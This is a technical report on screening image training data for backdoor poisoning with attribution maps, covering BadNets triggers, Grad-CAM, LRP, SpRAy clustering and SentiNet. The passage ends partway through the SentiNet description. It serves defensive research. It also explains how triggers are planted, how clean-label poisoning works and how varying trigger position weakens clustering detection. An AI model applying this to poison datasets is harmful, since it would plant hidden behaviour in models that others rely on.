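# Finding backdoor poisoning in training data with attribution maps

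## Backdoor poisoning, attribution maps and the screening task

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor might label ordinary photographs correctly but call a stop sign a speed-limit sign when there is a yellow square stuck on it. Attackers can plant a backdoor without access to the finished model by altering some of its training examples, which is called backdoor poisoning. The model then learns the backdoor when the victim trains it on those examples.

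Attribution maps are one way to find the altered examples. An attribution map estimates how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. For an image, these scores form a heatmap. If a few pixels in a corner account for the prediction "speed limit", the heatmap should be brightest there. A program that processes thousands of heatmaps might then pick out the poisoned images without anyone knowing in advance what the trigger looks like.

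### How a backdoor enters through the data

In *BadNets*, the standard demonstration of backdoor poisoning, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) altered MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy and gave the copies a false label. A network trained on the originals and the copies together classified ordinary digits about as well as one trained only on the originals, but it classified any digit with the bright pixel as the digit the attackers had chosen.

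Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, a study of chest radiographs, write the alteration as a formula:

x' = x(1 − m) + r·m

Here x is the clean image, x' the poisoned one and r the trigger pattern. The mask m is an array the same size as the image, with 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. For example, a strip of four pixels might have brightness (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0), where 0 is black and 1 is white. Suppose the mask is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the trigger is a white pixel, so that r is 1 in the last place. The first three pixels keep their values, because the formula multiplies them by 1 and adds nothing. The last becomes 0·0 + 1·1 = 1, so the poisoned strip is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1). The attacker then changes the image's label to the target class, which is the label the attacker wants the model to give whenever the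 trigger is present.

That trigger is localized, meaning it occupies a small region. If the mask may hold fractions, the formula also covers some diffuse triggers, which spread over much or all of the input. With 0.1 in every place of m and a pattern r = (1, 0, 0, 1), the clean strip becomes (0.28, 0.45, 0.81, 0.1). Every pixel changes a little and none stands out. Other diffuse triggers do not fit the formula. For example, WaNet, one of the attacks that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) test in *SCR*, bends the image slightly and adds no pattern. The distinction between localized and diffuse triggers matters a lot for heatmaps, which are easiest to read when the evidence is in one place.

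Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because ordinary test images carry no trigger. Gu and colleagues ran the single-pixel attack 90 times, once for every pair of a true digit and a false one. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor. On triggered images, the network gave the false label at least 99.91% of the time. With traffic signs, three sticker triggers each made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average clean accuracy went from 90.0% to between 87.1% and 90.2%. Under one of them, a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A careful tester might have noticed that drop, but could not have traced it to a sticker from the accuracy figure alone.

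The attack success rate measures how well the attack works. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not exclude images that already belong to the target class. The narrower definition is better because, without that exclusion, an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10% on a test set with ten equal classes.

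### What the attacker and the defender can do

In *BadNets*, the attacker trains the model on the victim's behalf, and Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings in some runs before the attack succeeded. Research on screening assumes a weaker attacker. Yang and colleagues assume a malicious data contributor who can change some images and, if necessary, their labels, but has no control over the model or its training. Qi and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter up to half the training set and knows the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the likely defences.

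An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning much less than half of the training data. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), a work on tracing predictions back to training examples, includes an experiment in which 1% of the training images had a 3×3 grid of black and white pixels in the corner. The attack success rate was close to 100%, and accuracy on clean images did not change.

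The defender in these studies holds the whole dataset and can train any model on it, but does not know the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate, or whether the data is poisoned at all. Many methods also need a trusted clean set, a small collection of examples known to be free of poison. Qi and colleagues use 250 to 2,000 such images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, and suggest that defenders could take and label the photographs themselves. Yang and colleagues use 30 per class. Clean sets of this size are easy to collect for photographs of cats and lorries, but harder when a specialist must label each example.

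The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. A reported rate needs a stated base, such as the whole dataset or one class. If a dataset has ten equal classes and an attacker poisons 1% of it, altering images from only one class, then 10% of that class is poisoned.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class, so a reviewer who compares each image with its label finds nothing wrong. The attack is harder to carry out because the model can fit correctly labelled images from their natural features, without relying much on the trigger. Yang and colleagues describe one method, label-consistent poisoning, that adds small perturbations to suppress those features. They could not get this attack or two other clean-label attacks past 80% success on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have many more classes than CIFAR-10.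 Part of the reason may be that, with 100 equal classes, an attacker confined to the target class can poison at most 1% of the training set.

### Three tasks that share the name "detection"

Papers on backdoors use "detection" for three different tasks. Screening means scoring every example in a training set and flagging some for removal or human review. Model-level detection tests whether a trained model has a backdoor. Input-level detection tries to block triggered inputs as they reach a deployed model; *TED++* (2025) compares it to a firewall.

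Qi and colleagues stress a practical advantage of screening, the subject here, which is that a cleaned dataset can be used to train any model. A defender can clean the data with a small network and then train a large one with a quite different design. But screening the victim's own training data cannot find backdoors that attackers insert by tampering with a model's weights directly or by publishing a compromised model for others to build on, both of which Abbasi and colleagues describe.

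This report also covers methods from the other two tasks where they apply to screening. Most come from input-level detection, because a poisoned training image is also a triggered input. Februus, for example, uses heatmaps to locate and remove suspicious regions from images that reach a deployed model, according to *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026). SentiNet uses a heatmap to find the decisive region of an image, then pastes that region onto clean images to see whether their predicted class changes. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) lists it among the methods for cleaning a dataset before training. These methods do not automatically transfer to screening, because an input-level detector works with a fixed model and one input at a time. A screener has the label of every example and can compare thousands of examples,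 but the model it examines has been trained on them.

### Four ways to compute an attribution map

**Gradient saliency** is the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixels. The size of a pixel's weight then gives its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score S with respect to the pixels. For the pixel in row i and column j the map is

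M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S / ∂x(i, j, c)|

where c runs over the colour channels. One backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives at once. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, notes that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

A derivative measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which is not quite the same as how much the pixel contributes to it. Suppose a linear model scores the target class with weights (0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 5) on the four-pixel strip. The saliency map is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5), with by far the largest value at the trigger pixel. But the map is the same for the clean strip, where that pixel is black and adds nothing to the score. In a real network the derivatives vary from image to image, and this can also work against the defender. If the trigger has pushed the score so high that small changes no longer affect it, the derivative at the trigger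 may be close to zero.

**Grad-CAM** works on the network's internal feature maps instead of the pixels. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids, called channels, each of which responds to some feature at each location. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the last convolutional layer. They compute a weight for each channel k by averaging the derivatives of the class score y over the Z positions of the channel's grid Aₖ, and then add up the grids with those weights:

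αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, leaving only evidence for the class. Suppose one 2×2 channel responds to the real object, with values 0.8 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.1 and 0 in the bottom row. Another responds to the trigger, with a 1 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. If their weights for the target class are −0.5 and 2, the weighted sum is −0.4 and −0.3 in the top row and −0.05 and 2 in the bottom row. After ReLU, only the 2 in the trigger's corner remains.

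The drawback of Grad-CAM is its low resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer gives a 14×14 map. For an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16×16 pixels, and a 3×3 trigger fills less than 4% of one block. Grad-CAM can therefore show roughly where such a trigger is, but not its outline.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** asks how to divide the score itself among the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require that the total stay the same at every layer: the relevance of all neurons in a layer must add up to the network's output. The procedure begins at the output and works backwards. Each neuron k passes its relevance Rₖ down to its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it, so that input i gets

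Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where a is an input's activation and w the weight of its connection. If a neuron has relevance 2 and its two inputs supplied 3 and −1, they get 3 and −1, which again add up to 2. On the linear strip, LRP gives the last pixel a relevance of 5 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, which is the difference that the gradient missed.

The basic rule fails when the sum in the denominator is zero, and later variants change it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant that gives extra weight to positive connections. Bach and colleagues state that LRP is a set of constraints and not a single algorithm, so two defenders who both report using LRP may have different maps of the same image.

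**Occlusion** needs no access to the inside of the model. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image with a grey square and recorded the classifier's output. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, moving the square in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom produces a heatmap of the changes in output. Related masking methods search for the region to hide or keep instead of sliding a fixed square. If a poisoned image has a false label, covering the trigger may return the prediction to the true class, but no single square will do this if the trigger is spread across the image.

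Covering a region also differs from removing it, because the filler can itself affect the score. On the linear strip, covering the white trigger pixel with a grey value of 0.5 lowers the score by 2.5. Covering the black pixel of the clean strip with the same grey raises the score by 2.5, because the grey acts as half a trigger. Partly for this reason, some researchers fill the square with random pixels, though the choice of filler always affects the map. Occlusion is also slow. Moving a 16-pixel square 8 pixels at a time across a 224×224 image takes 729 runs of the model, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

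### From heatmaps to a screen

The chest radiograph collection that Nwadike and colleagues used holds 112,120 images. Looking at each one for an assumed five seconds would take about 156 hours, or nearly four working weeks. At the same rate, the 1.2 million training images of the ImageNet challenge would take about 1,670 hours. Anders and colleagues call manual inspection of datasets on this scale hopeless. Heatmaps alone do not save time, since there is one for every image and a person must still look at it. They save time only when a program scores them and a person looks at the few that stand out. If that is one radiograph in fifty, the review takes about three hours.

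In the usual workflow, the defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data without any protection, which lets the attack succeed. For each training example, the defender then computes an attribution map of the classifier's prediction, reduces the map to a score and flags the examples whose scores stand out. A person reviews the flagged examples or a program drops them, and the defender trains a new model on the rest. Qi and colleagues call this the post-hoc workflow and find it in most earlier work on poisoned samples, whether or not that work uses attribution maps. They describe the defender's goal as catching as many poisoned samples as possible while keeping the false positive rate, the share of clean examples wrongly flagged, under a fixed limit.

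Computing the maps is routine, but the methods differ in how they turn a map into a score. Some compare the maps of all the examples in a class and look for an unusual cluster. Others cut out the region that a map highlights and test its effect on other inputs.

There is good evidence that the last step, retraining, works when the flags are accurate. After Yang and colleagues removed the samples their detector flagged and retrained, the average attack success rate fell below 1%, and overall clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of what perfect removal would have given. Their detector uses internal activations rather than heatmaps, but the retraining step is the same however the samples are flagged.

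An attribution map explains what a trained model does, so it can show the trigger only if the model has learned the trigger. The clearest measurements of how detection depends on backdoor strength come from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, who tested two activation-based detectors against strong and weak versions of the same attacks. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned sample above a random clean one, with 0.5 as chance. When they lowered the poisoning rate and made the trigger fainter, AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.731 for one detector and from 0.985 to 0.685 for the other. Across a wider range of attacks and detectors, AUROC correlated at 0.71 with backdoor strength, measured by how far the trigger shifts the most responsive neurons. That leaves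 about half the variation unexplained, but stronger backdoors tended to be easier to detect, and there is no reason to expect attribution maps to be different.

A backdoor too weak to detect may also be too weak to do harm, unless the defender screens with a small model and then trains a larger one on the same data, since the larger model may learn a trigger that the small one ignored. Published results offer little evidence on this case. Yang and colleagues, for instance, restrict their main comparison to attacks with a success rate above 80%. Zhang and colleagues change the training procedure so that the screening model learns the backdoor more strongly, which raised the share of poisoned samples caught by about 34% on average.

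Methods that look for a conspicuous region in the heatmap also assume that the trigger is localized. Qi and colleagues object that this assumption fails for many attacks. It does fail for the blended and warped triggers described above.

### Natural shortcuts

A screen can also flag natural shortcuts, which are features that no attacker planted but that happen to correlate with a label and that the model exploits. Researchers also call them Clever Hans artefacts, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language. Anders and colleagues use coloured digits to show how a shortcut differs from a backdoor. In the shortcut version, blue appears only on digits of a single class, which have their correct label. In the backdoor version, blue appears on digits of every class except the target, and all the blue digits are labelled as the target class.

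In the backdoor version, only the colour predicts the false label, so the model must rely on it. In the shortcut version, the digit's shape also predicts the label, and the colour influences the model less. Anders and colleagues conclude that natural shortcuts are harder to detect than planted triggers.

Their comparison assumes false labels. In clean-label poisoning, however, the attacker's trigger is statistically like a shortcut, because it appears on correctly labelled images of one class, next to genuine evidence for that class. A heatmap may reveal such a feature but not whether someone put it there on purpose. The reviewer has to decide, and deleting every image with a harmless shortcut also discards whatever else the model could have learned from those images. Anders and colleagues add that telling a shortcut from a legitimate feature often takes expert knowledge of the field the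 images come from.

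## Clustering attribution maps across a whole dataset: Spectral Relevance Analysis

One bright corner in one heatmap is weak evidence of poisoning, because it could also come from a watermark, a piece of background or noise in the map. If the heatmaps of two hundred images with the same label all have the same bright corner, it is probably not there by chance. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is a procedure for finding such groups without looking at every map. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to find natural shortcuts. It needs only a trained model, the images and their labels, so a defender can also run it on data that may contain a planted trigger.

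### From maps to clusters

The defender picks a class, say "speed limit", and computes an attribution map of that class's score for every training image with that label. For a mislabelled stop sign, the map shows which pixels make the model call it a speed-limit sign. The defender repeats this for every class because the target class is unknown. Working class by class also reduces the number of pairs of maps to compare. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP, but Anders and colleagues note that their extended version does not depend on any particular attribution method.

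Next, the defender shrinks the maps to a common small size. For example, summing the relevance in blocks of 8×8 pixels reduces a 224×224 map from 50,176 numbers to 784. This speeds up the comparison. It also makes the maps less sensitive to small shifts, because a trigger that moves by a pixel or two usually stays in the same block.

The defender then links each map to the maps most like it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a common way to do this. Each map keeps links only to its few nearest neighbours, and the link between maps i and j has the strength

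sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here hᵢ is map i written as a list of numbers, ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and σ sets how fast the strength falls as the maps become less alike. All other pairs have strength 0. The strengths form a matrix S, from which the defender computes the graph Laplacian

L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with the total strength of each map's links. The original version of SpRAy uses a symmetric variant of this matrix that works in much the same way.

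The Laplacian L acts on a list of numbers, one for each map. Multiplying the list by L replaces each map's number with the difference between it and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector is a list that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is close to zero, every map has nearly the same number as its neighbours, so the numbers can differ much only between groups of maps that have few or weak links to each other. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues therefore show where the graph splits into such groups.

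The defender keeps a few of these eigenvectors, which reduces each map from hundreds of numbers to a handful, called its spectral embedding. A clustering algorithm such as k-means then sorts the embedded maps into groups, and a jump in the sorted list of eigenvalues (an eigengap) indicates how many groups there are. Delzer and Bender observe that Lapuschkin and colleagues give no explicit reason for using eigenvectors instead of clustering the maps directly. One reason may be that spectral clustering handles elongated or curved groups, which k-means tends to split.

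### Six maps worked through

Suppose six training images have the label "speed limit". Three show speed-limit signs. An attacker mislabelled the other three, which show stop signs with a yellow sticker in the bottom right corner. After shrinking, each image's attribution map has four cells whose relevance adds up to 10.

| Image | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
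| Clean 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Clean 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Clean 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Poisoned 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Poisoned 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Poisoned 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Any two clean maps differ by 1 in two cells, as do any two poisoned maps, so the squared distance between maps of the same kind is 2. The squared distance between a clean map and a poisoned one is 108 or 110, mostly because of the 9 in the bottom right cell. If each map keeps links to its two nearest neighbours, no link joins a clean map to a poisoned one. With σ = 1, every link has strength exp(−1), or about 0.37.

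Each map has two equally strong links, so each neighbour has a weight of one half in the average. The row of the Laplacian for Clean 1 is (1, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0). If every clean map is given the number 1 and every poisoned map 0, multiplying this list by the Laplacian gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for each clean map and 0 for each poisoned map. The list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, and so is the opposite list, with 0 for clean maps and 1 for poisoned ones. The other four eigenvalues are all 1.5, and the jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. In the embedding, every clean map sits at (1, 0) and every poisoned map at (0, 1), so any clustering algorithm will separate them.

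Real maps rarely split so neatly. Suppose every clean map were also linked to every poisoned one, a tenth as strongly as maps within a group are linked. The eigenvalues would then be 0, 0.26 and 1.43, with 1.43 occurring four times. The list for 0 has the same number for all six maps, so it carries no information about the groups. The list for 0.26 has 1 for the clean maps and −1 for the poisoned ones, so the two groups would still be easy to tell apart.

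The poisoned maps form a cluster because the sticker accounts for most of the score and is in the same place every time. Its share of the score is so large because nothing else in a picture of a stop sign supports the label "speed limit". Clustering the photographs themselves would work much less well, because the differences between two street scenes would far outweigh the sticker they share.

An attacker can weaken the second reason by varying the trigger's position. If Poisoned 1 had its sticker in the top left corner, its map might be (9, 0, 0, 1). Its squared distance would be 146 to the other two poisoned maps but only 44 to Clean 1, so the three poisoned images would no longer form one group. Rare triggers are also harder to separate. With two poisoned images in the class and two neighbours per map, each poisoned map has to link to a clean one, and the separation depends on how weak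 that link is.

### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried the method on PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One of their classifiers was a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier that does not use a deep network. Its maps for "horse" fell into four clusters. The relevance lay on a horse and its rider in one cluster, on hurdles and other parts of the riding scene in another, and on a source tag in the remaining two. The tag is a small line of text that appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

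The tag produced two clusters, one of portrait-format pictures and one of landscape-format pictures. Presumably the tag ends up in a different place in each format, which has the same effect as moving the sticker. The model relied on the tag. When the researchers cut it out of horse pictures, the prediction became much weaker, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

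Researchers already knew about the horse tag from individual heatmaps, which makes the aeroplane result better evidence that clustering can reveal what manual inspection misses. A deep network trained on the same classes accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others. The padding on aeroplane images was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. Large eigengaps for "aeroplane" led them to it, and changing the padding method then strongly affected the network's output.

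### Ranking classes by separability

Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the eigenvalues of each class by eye to find suspicious classes. That is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders and colleagues replaced this step with a score that ranks the classes automatically.

They cluster the spectral embedding of a class several times, for example with different numbers of clusters, because nobody knows the right number in advance. For each clustering they use Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them. It needs two matrices, the within-cluster scatter S_w and the between-cluster scatter S_b:

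S_w = Σₖ Σ_(x in cluster k) (x − μₖ)(x − μₖ)ᵀ

S_b = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

Here x is the embedding of one map, μₖ is the mean of cluster k and μ is the mean of the whole class. The separability R of a clustering C is the ratio of the two scatters along the direction w in which that ratio is largest:

R(C) = max over w of (wᵀ S_b w) / (wᵀ S_w w)

The score of the class, τ, is the average of R over the set K of all the clusterings:

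τ = (1/|K|) Σ_(C in K) R(C)

The ratio R is easy to check in one dimension, where the matrices are single numbers. Suppose the clean maps of a class have embeddings 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and the poisoned maps have embeddings −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1. The cluster means are 1 and −1, so the between-cluster scatter is 2. The within-cluster scatter is 0.04, so R is 50. Now suppose a class has no real groups, and the embeddings of its six maps are evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5. Splitting them in the middle gives a between-cluster scatter of 0.18, a within-cluster scatter of 0.16 and an R of about 1.1.

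The formula for S_b does not weight clusters by size, so a small group of poisoned images can raise the score as much as a large one. This helps detect poisoning, but a few odd, harmless images can also raise the score.

A defender can start with the class that has the highest τ. To find the cluster most responsible for a high score, Anders and colleagues leave out one cluster at a time, recompute τ, and pick the cluster whose removal lowers it the most. They also plot the embedding in two dimensions so that a reviewer can see which groups lie far from the rest and inspect their images and heatmaps.

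### The tests on coloured digits and ImageNet

For a controlled test, Anders and colleagues made ten versions of MNIST, one for each digit. In each version, they coloured 20% of the images of one digit and left everything else white. The labels stayed correct. They trained a small convolutional network on each version, linked each attribution map to four neighbours, kept two eigenvectors and split the class into two clusters. To check whether each network had learned to use the colour as a shortcut, they coloured an entire validation set and measured how far accuracy fell from its usual 98–99%.

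The coloured and white images separated clearly for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9, which also had high values of τ, but not for 2, 4, 5 and 8. The misses for 2 and 4 are harmless, because the network had hardly learned to connect the colour with the digit, so there was little for a map to show. The miss for 8 is a real failure, because the network often classified coloured digits as 8 but τ was close to 0. Conversely, τ was high for 1 even though colouring the images confused the network relatively little.

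Six digits out of ten is a rough estimate because it is based on one network per digit. The test is also hard, since natural shortcuts are harder to detect than triggers with false labels. On a similar shortcut in CIFAR-10, an activation-based detector did no better than chance.

The researchers kept the relevance of the red, green and blue channels separate, which probably helped a lot. People who draw heatmaps often add the channels together, but a blue 3 and a white 3 cover the same pixels, so adding them here would have hidden much of the difference. The researchers knew that the shortcut was a colour, whereas a defender who does not know the trigger has to make such choices without that information.

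The second test used the real ImageNet training data and VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. Anders and colleagues computed τ for all 1,000 classes, then examined 103 by hand for artefacts: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. For each group, they used AUROC to measure how well τ separated the classes with an artefact from those without.

In the top 20, AUROC was high. In the other two groups τ did no better than chance, which the researchers attribute to how rarely they found artefacts there. AUROC is defined only if a group contains at least one class with an artefact, so at least one of the 20 lowest-scoring classes must have had one. A defender can therefore use τ to decide which classes to inspect first, but a low τ does not show that a class is clean. The reference labels are also less reliable than in the MNIST test. The researchers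 describe their own judgements as subjective, and a reviewer who knows that a class has a high score may look harder for artefacts in it.

The artefacts varied. Many pictures of garbage trucks had the same watermark. In the class "stole", a kind of shawl, one cluster showed shawls on mannequins, with high relevance on the mannequin's head. Pictures of cartons had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the centre and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. Pictures of mountain bikes had a grey border. In the class "laptop", which had a very high score, a large cluster consisted of nearly identical pictures of a computer-generated laptop lid, seen from one angle, with different patterns printed on it.

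### Testing and removing what a cluster reveals

A feature can form a tight cluster with bright heatmaps and still have little influence on the model. Anders and colleagues tested the influence of several ImageNet artefacts by cutting them out and inserting them into every image of a validation set with 100 classes. Accuracy collapsed when they inserted the cutting pattern from the class "jigsaw puzzle", but the garbage-truck watermark made only a slight difference, which surprised them because its cluster stood out so clearly. A defender can run the same check on a suspicious pattern. If inserting it into other images changes their predictions to the suspected target class, the pattern works as a trigger, whether or not an attacker planted it.

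Anders and colleagues also propose two alternatives to deleting the flagged images. The first adds the artefact to images of all classes and continues training, so that the artefact no longer predicts any particular label. The second leaves the training data and the weights unchanged. It finds the direction in the network's activations that separates images with the artefact from images without it, then moves every image's activations to the same position along that direction.

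They tried the second method on ISIC 2019, a collection of photographs of skin lesions. Colourful band-aids appear there only next to melanocytic naevi, which are harmless moles. A network that treats a band-aid as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a melanoma. The researchers trained a network that classified 82.15% of held-out images correctly. When they added the band-aid direction to the activations of every image in a late layer, the average probability of the true class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the probability of "melanocytic naevus" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. The correction returned both values almost to their original levels.

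This recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers removed the same direction they had added. The heatmaps of three unaltered photographs with band-aids are better evidence. After the correction, relevance fell on the band-aids and rose on the moles. The experiment tests removal, not detection, because the researchers already knew about the band-aids and did not use SpRAy to discover them.

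### An independent test in 2026

Delzer and Bender tested how accurately SpRAy can pick out individual images. They used it to label images for methods that correct a biased model, then compared the results with those from the true labels. They did not compare SpRAy with other detectors. They consider hand labelling the only general alternative for producing these labels.

Most of their datasets had 1,000 images in two equal classes, with a shortcut that matched the class in 98% of images. In one dataset, the task was to recognise smiling faces, and every picture had a watermark that was usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. Ten images in each class broke the pattern, and SpRAy had to find them. The table covers the dataset versions in which both classes had ten such exceptions. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

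| Task and shortcut | Class | Exceptions | Images in the cluster | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square; brightness of the background | Dark square | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Bright square | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Smiling; boldness of a watermark | Not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| | Smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Cancer in tissue; colour cast of the hospital's images | Healthy | 10 | no usable result | – |
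| | Cancer | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Blond hair; gender | Both | 10 each | no usable result | – |

The results were almost perfect for the artificial squares and worsened as the shortcut became more complex. Of the 30 faces in the cluster for "not smiling", 24 did not belong there. The cluster would not be accurate enough for automatic deletion, but it would still have some value as a screen, because a reviewer who looked at 30 images instead of 500 would find six of the ten exceptions.

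Backdoors may be easier to find than the exceptions in these datasets. All poisoned samples share a trigger that supports their false label, whereas the exceptions carry a shortcut that counts against their label. The networks often memorised such exceptions during training, so their maps may have little in common. However, attackers do poison as little as 2% of a class, and ten images are few for any clustering method.

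Errors in the SpRAy labels also carried over to the corrected models. One dataset contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the task is to recognise a follicle's growth stage and the shortcut is its size. Delzer and Bender measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut and averaged the results. The uncorrected network scored 72.5%. A correction method that penalises sensitivity to the shortcut scored 79.8% with the true labels but only 68.8% with SpRAy labels, which is worse than no correction.

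Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the best method on this dataset at 83.9%, does not need such labels. It uses a generative model to alter each image until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then decides whether the altered image belongs to the new class. If it does not, the network has relied on the wrong feature, and the altered image goes into the training set with its original label. The method scored highest on six of nine datasets, even when its competitors had the true labels. But Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each original, so a dataset of 1,000 images requires about 4,000 judgements. Their teacher was a network trained on balanced data instead of a human expert, and a defender with a suspect dataset would not have such a network. The method also repairs a model without identifying which training images to remove.

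### The decisions left to a person

A defender can cluster relevance maps from any layer of the network, not only the pixels, because LRP assigns relevance to every layer as it works back to the input. Using the relevance of internal features could help with a trigger that changes position, because deeper layers respond to a feature in much the same way wherever it appears. No single layer suits every artefact, however. Anders and colleagues found that laptops and mountain bikes separated best at the pixel level, and swimming trunks at an intermediate layer.

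In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the choice of layer affected label quality more than any other setting. A middle layer worked best for the squares and one of the last layers for most other datasets. They found these layers by trial and error, and how good the heatmaps looked did not reliably predict how well they clustered. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, so they could recognise a good result. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their labels, and a defender facing an unknown trigger would not have it.

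Delzer and Bender tried four clustering algorithms on the embeddings but almost never got usable labels, perhaps because one group was so much larger than the other. They got much better results by doing this step manually too, plotting the embeddings in two dimensions and outlining the groups by hand. UMAP, one of the two plotting methods they used, separated the groups more sharply but often split the larger group into several pieces, which could mislead a reviewer who does not know how many groups to expect.

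The reviewer must then decide which clusters contain an artefact, and the order of the clusters is not a reliable guide. For "swimming trunks", Anders and colleagues divided the maps into 32 clusters. The two that contributed most to the score contained similar-looking but valid pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third contained an artefact, men's bare upper bodies, which the model was using as evidence for the class. Automatically deleting the most separable cluster would have removed valid images and left the artefact in the dataset.

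A conspicuous artefact can also hide the one that matters. Delzer and Bender wanted to find the colour cast in the tissue images, but the maps clustered around a black bar that covered part of a few images. In the pictures of blond people, the maps clustered by background colour instead of gender. These discoveries are useful for auditing a dataset for shortcuts, but someone searching for a backdoor has reason to keep looking after finding the first artefact.

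Finally, a reviewer has to decide whether an artefact is an attack. This is usually easy when the poisoned images have false labels, because the reviewer can open the cluster and see, for example, stop signs labelled "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning the labels are correct, so the reviewer has to find out where the images came from.

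## Pasting the highlighted region onto clean images: SentiNet

Clustering relies on many similar maps, so it can miss a trigger that appears in only a few images or in a different place each time. SentiNet tests each image separately. It cuts out the region that most influenced the model's prediction, pastes it onto other images and counts how often the model makes the same prediction. If a yellow sticker cut from one stop sign makes the model call dozens of other signs "speed limit", the sticker works as a trigger, even if it is rare in the dataset. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) designed SentiNet to check images arriving at a deployed model, so a defender has to adapt it to screen training data.

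### Cutting out and pasting the region

SentiNet starts with an image and the class y that the model predicts for it. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for y and keeps every part of the image where the heatmap reaches at least 15% of its maximum. The resulting mask is often too large. For example, when a photograph contains a face and a trigger, the mask may cover both.

To trim the mask, SentiNet first finds other classes in the image. An algorithm called selective search splits the image into segments along its edges and patterns, and the model classifies each segment. SentiNet takes the two classes other than y that the model predicted with the most confidence and subtracts their Grad-CAM masks from the mask for y. On a stop sign with a sticker, the model would probably classify a segment without the sticker as "stop", and subtracting the "stop" mask would leave mainly the sticker.

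SentiNet then pastes the region onto a set of clean images and records

F = the number of these images that the model now assigns to y

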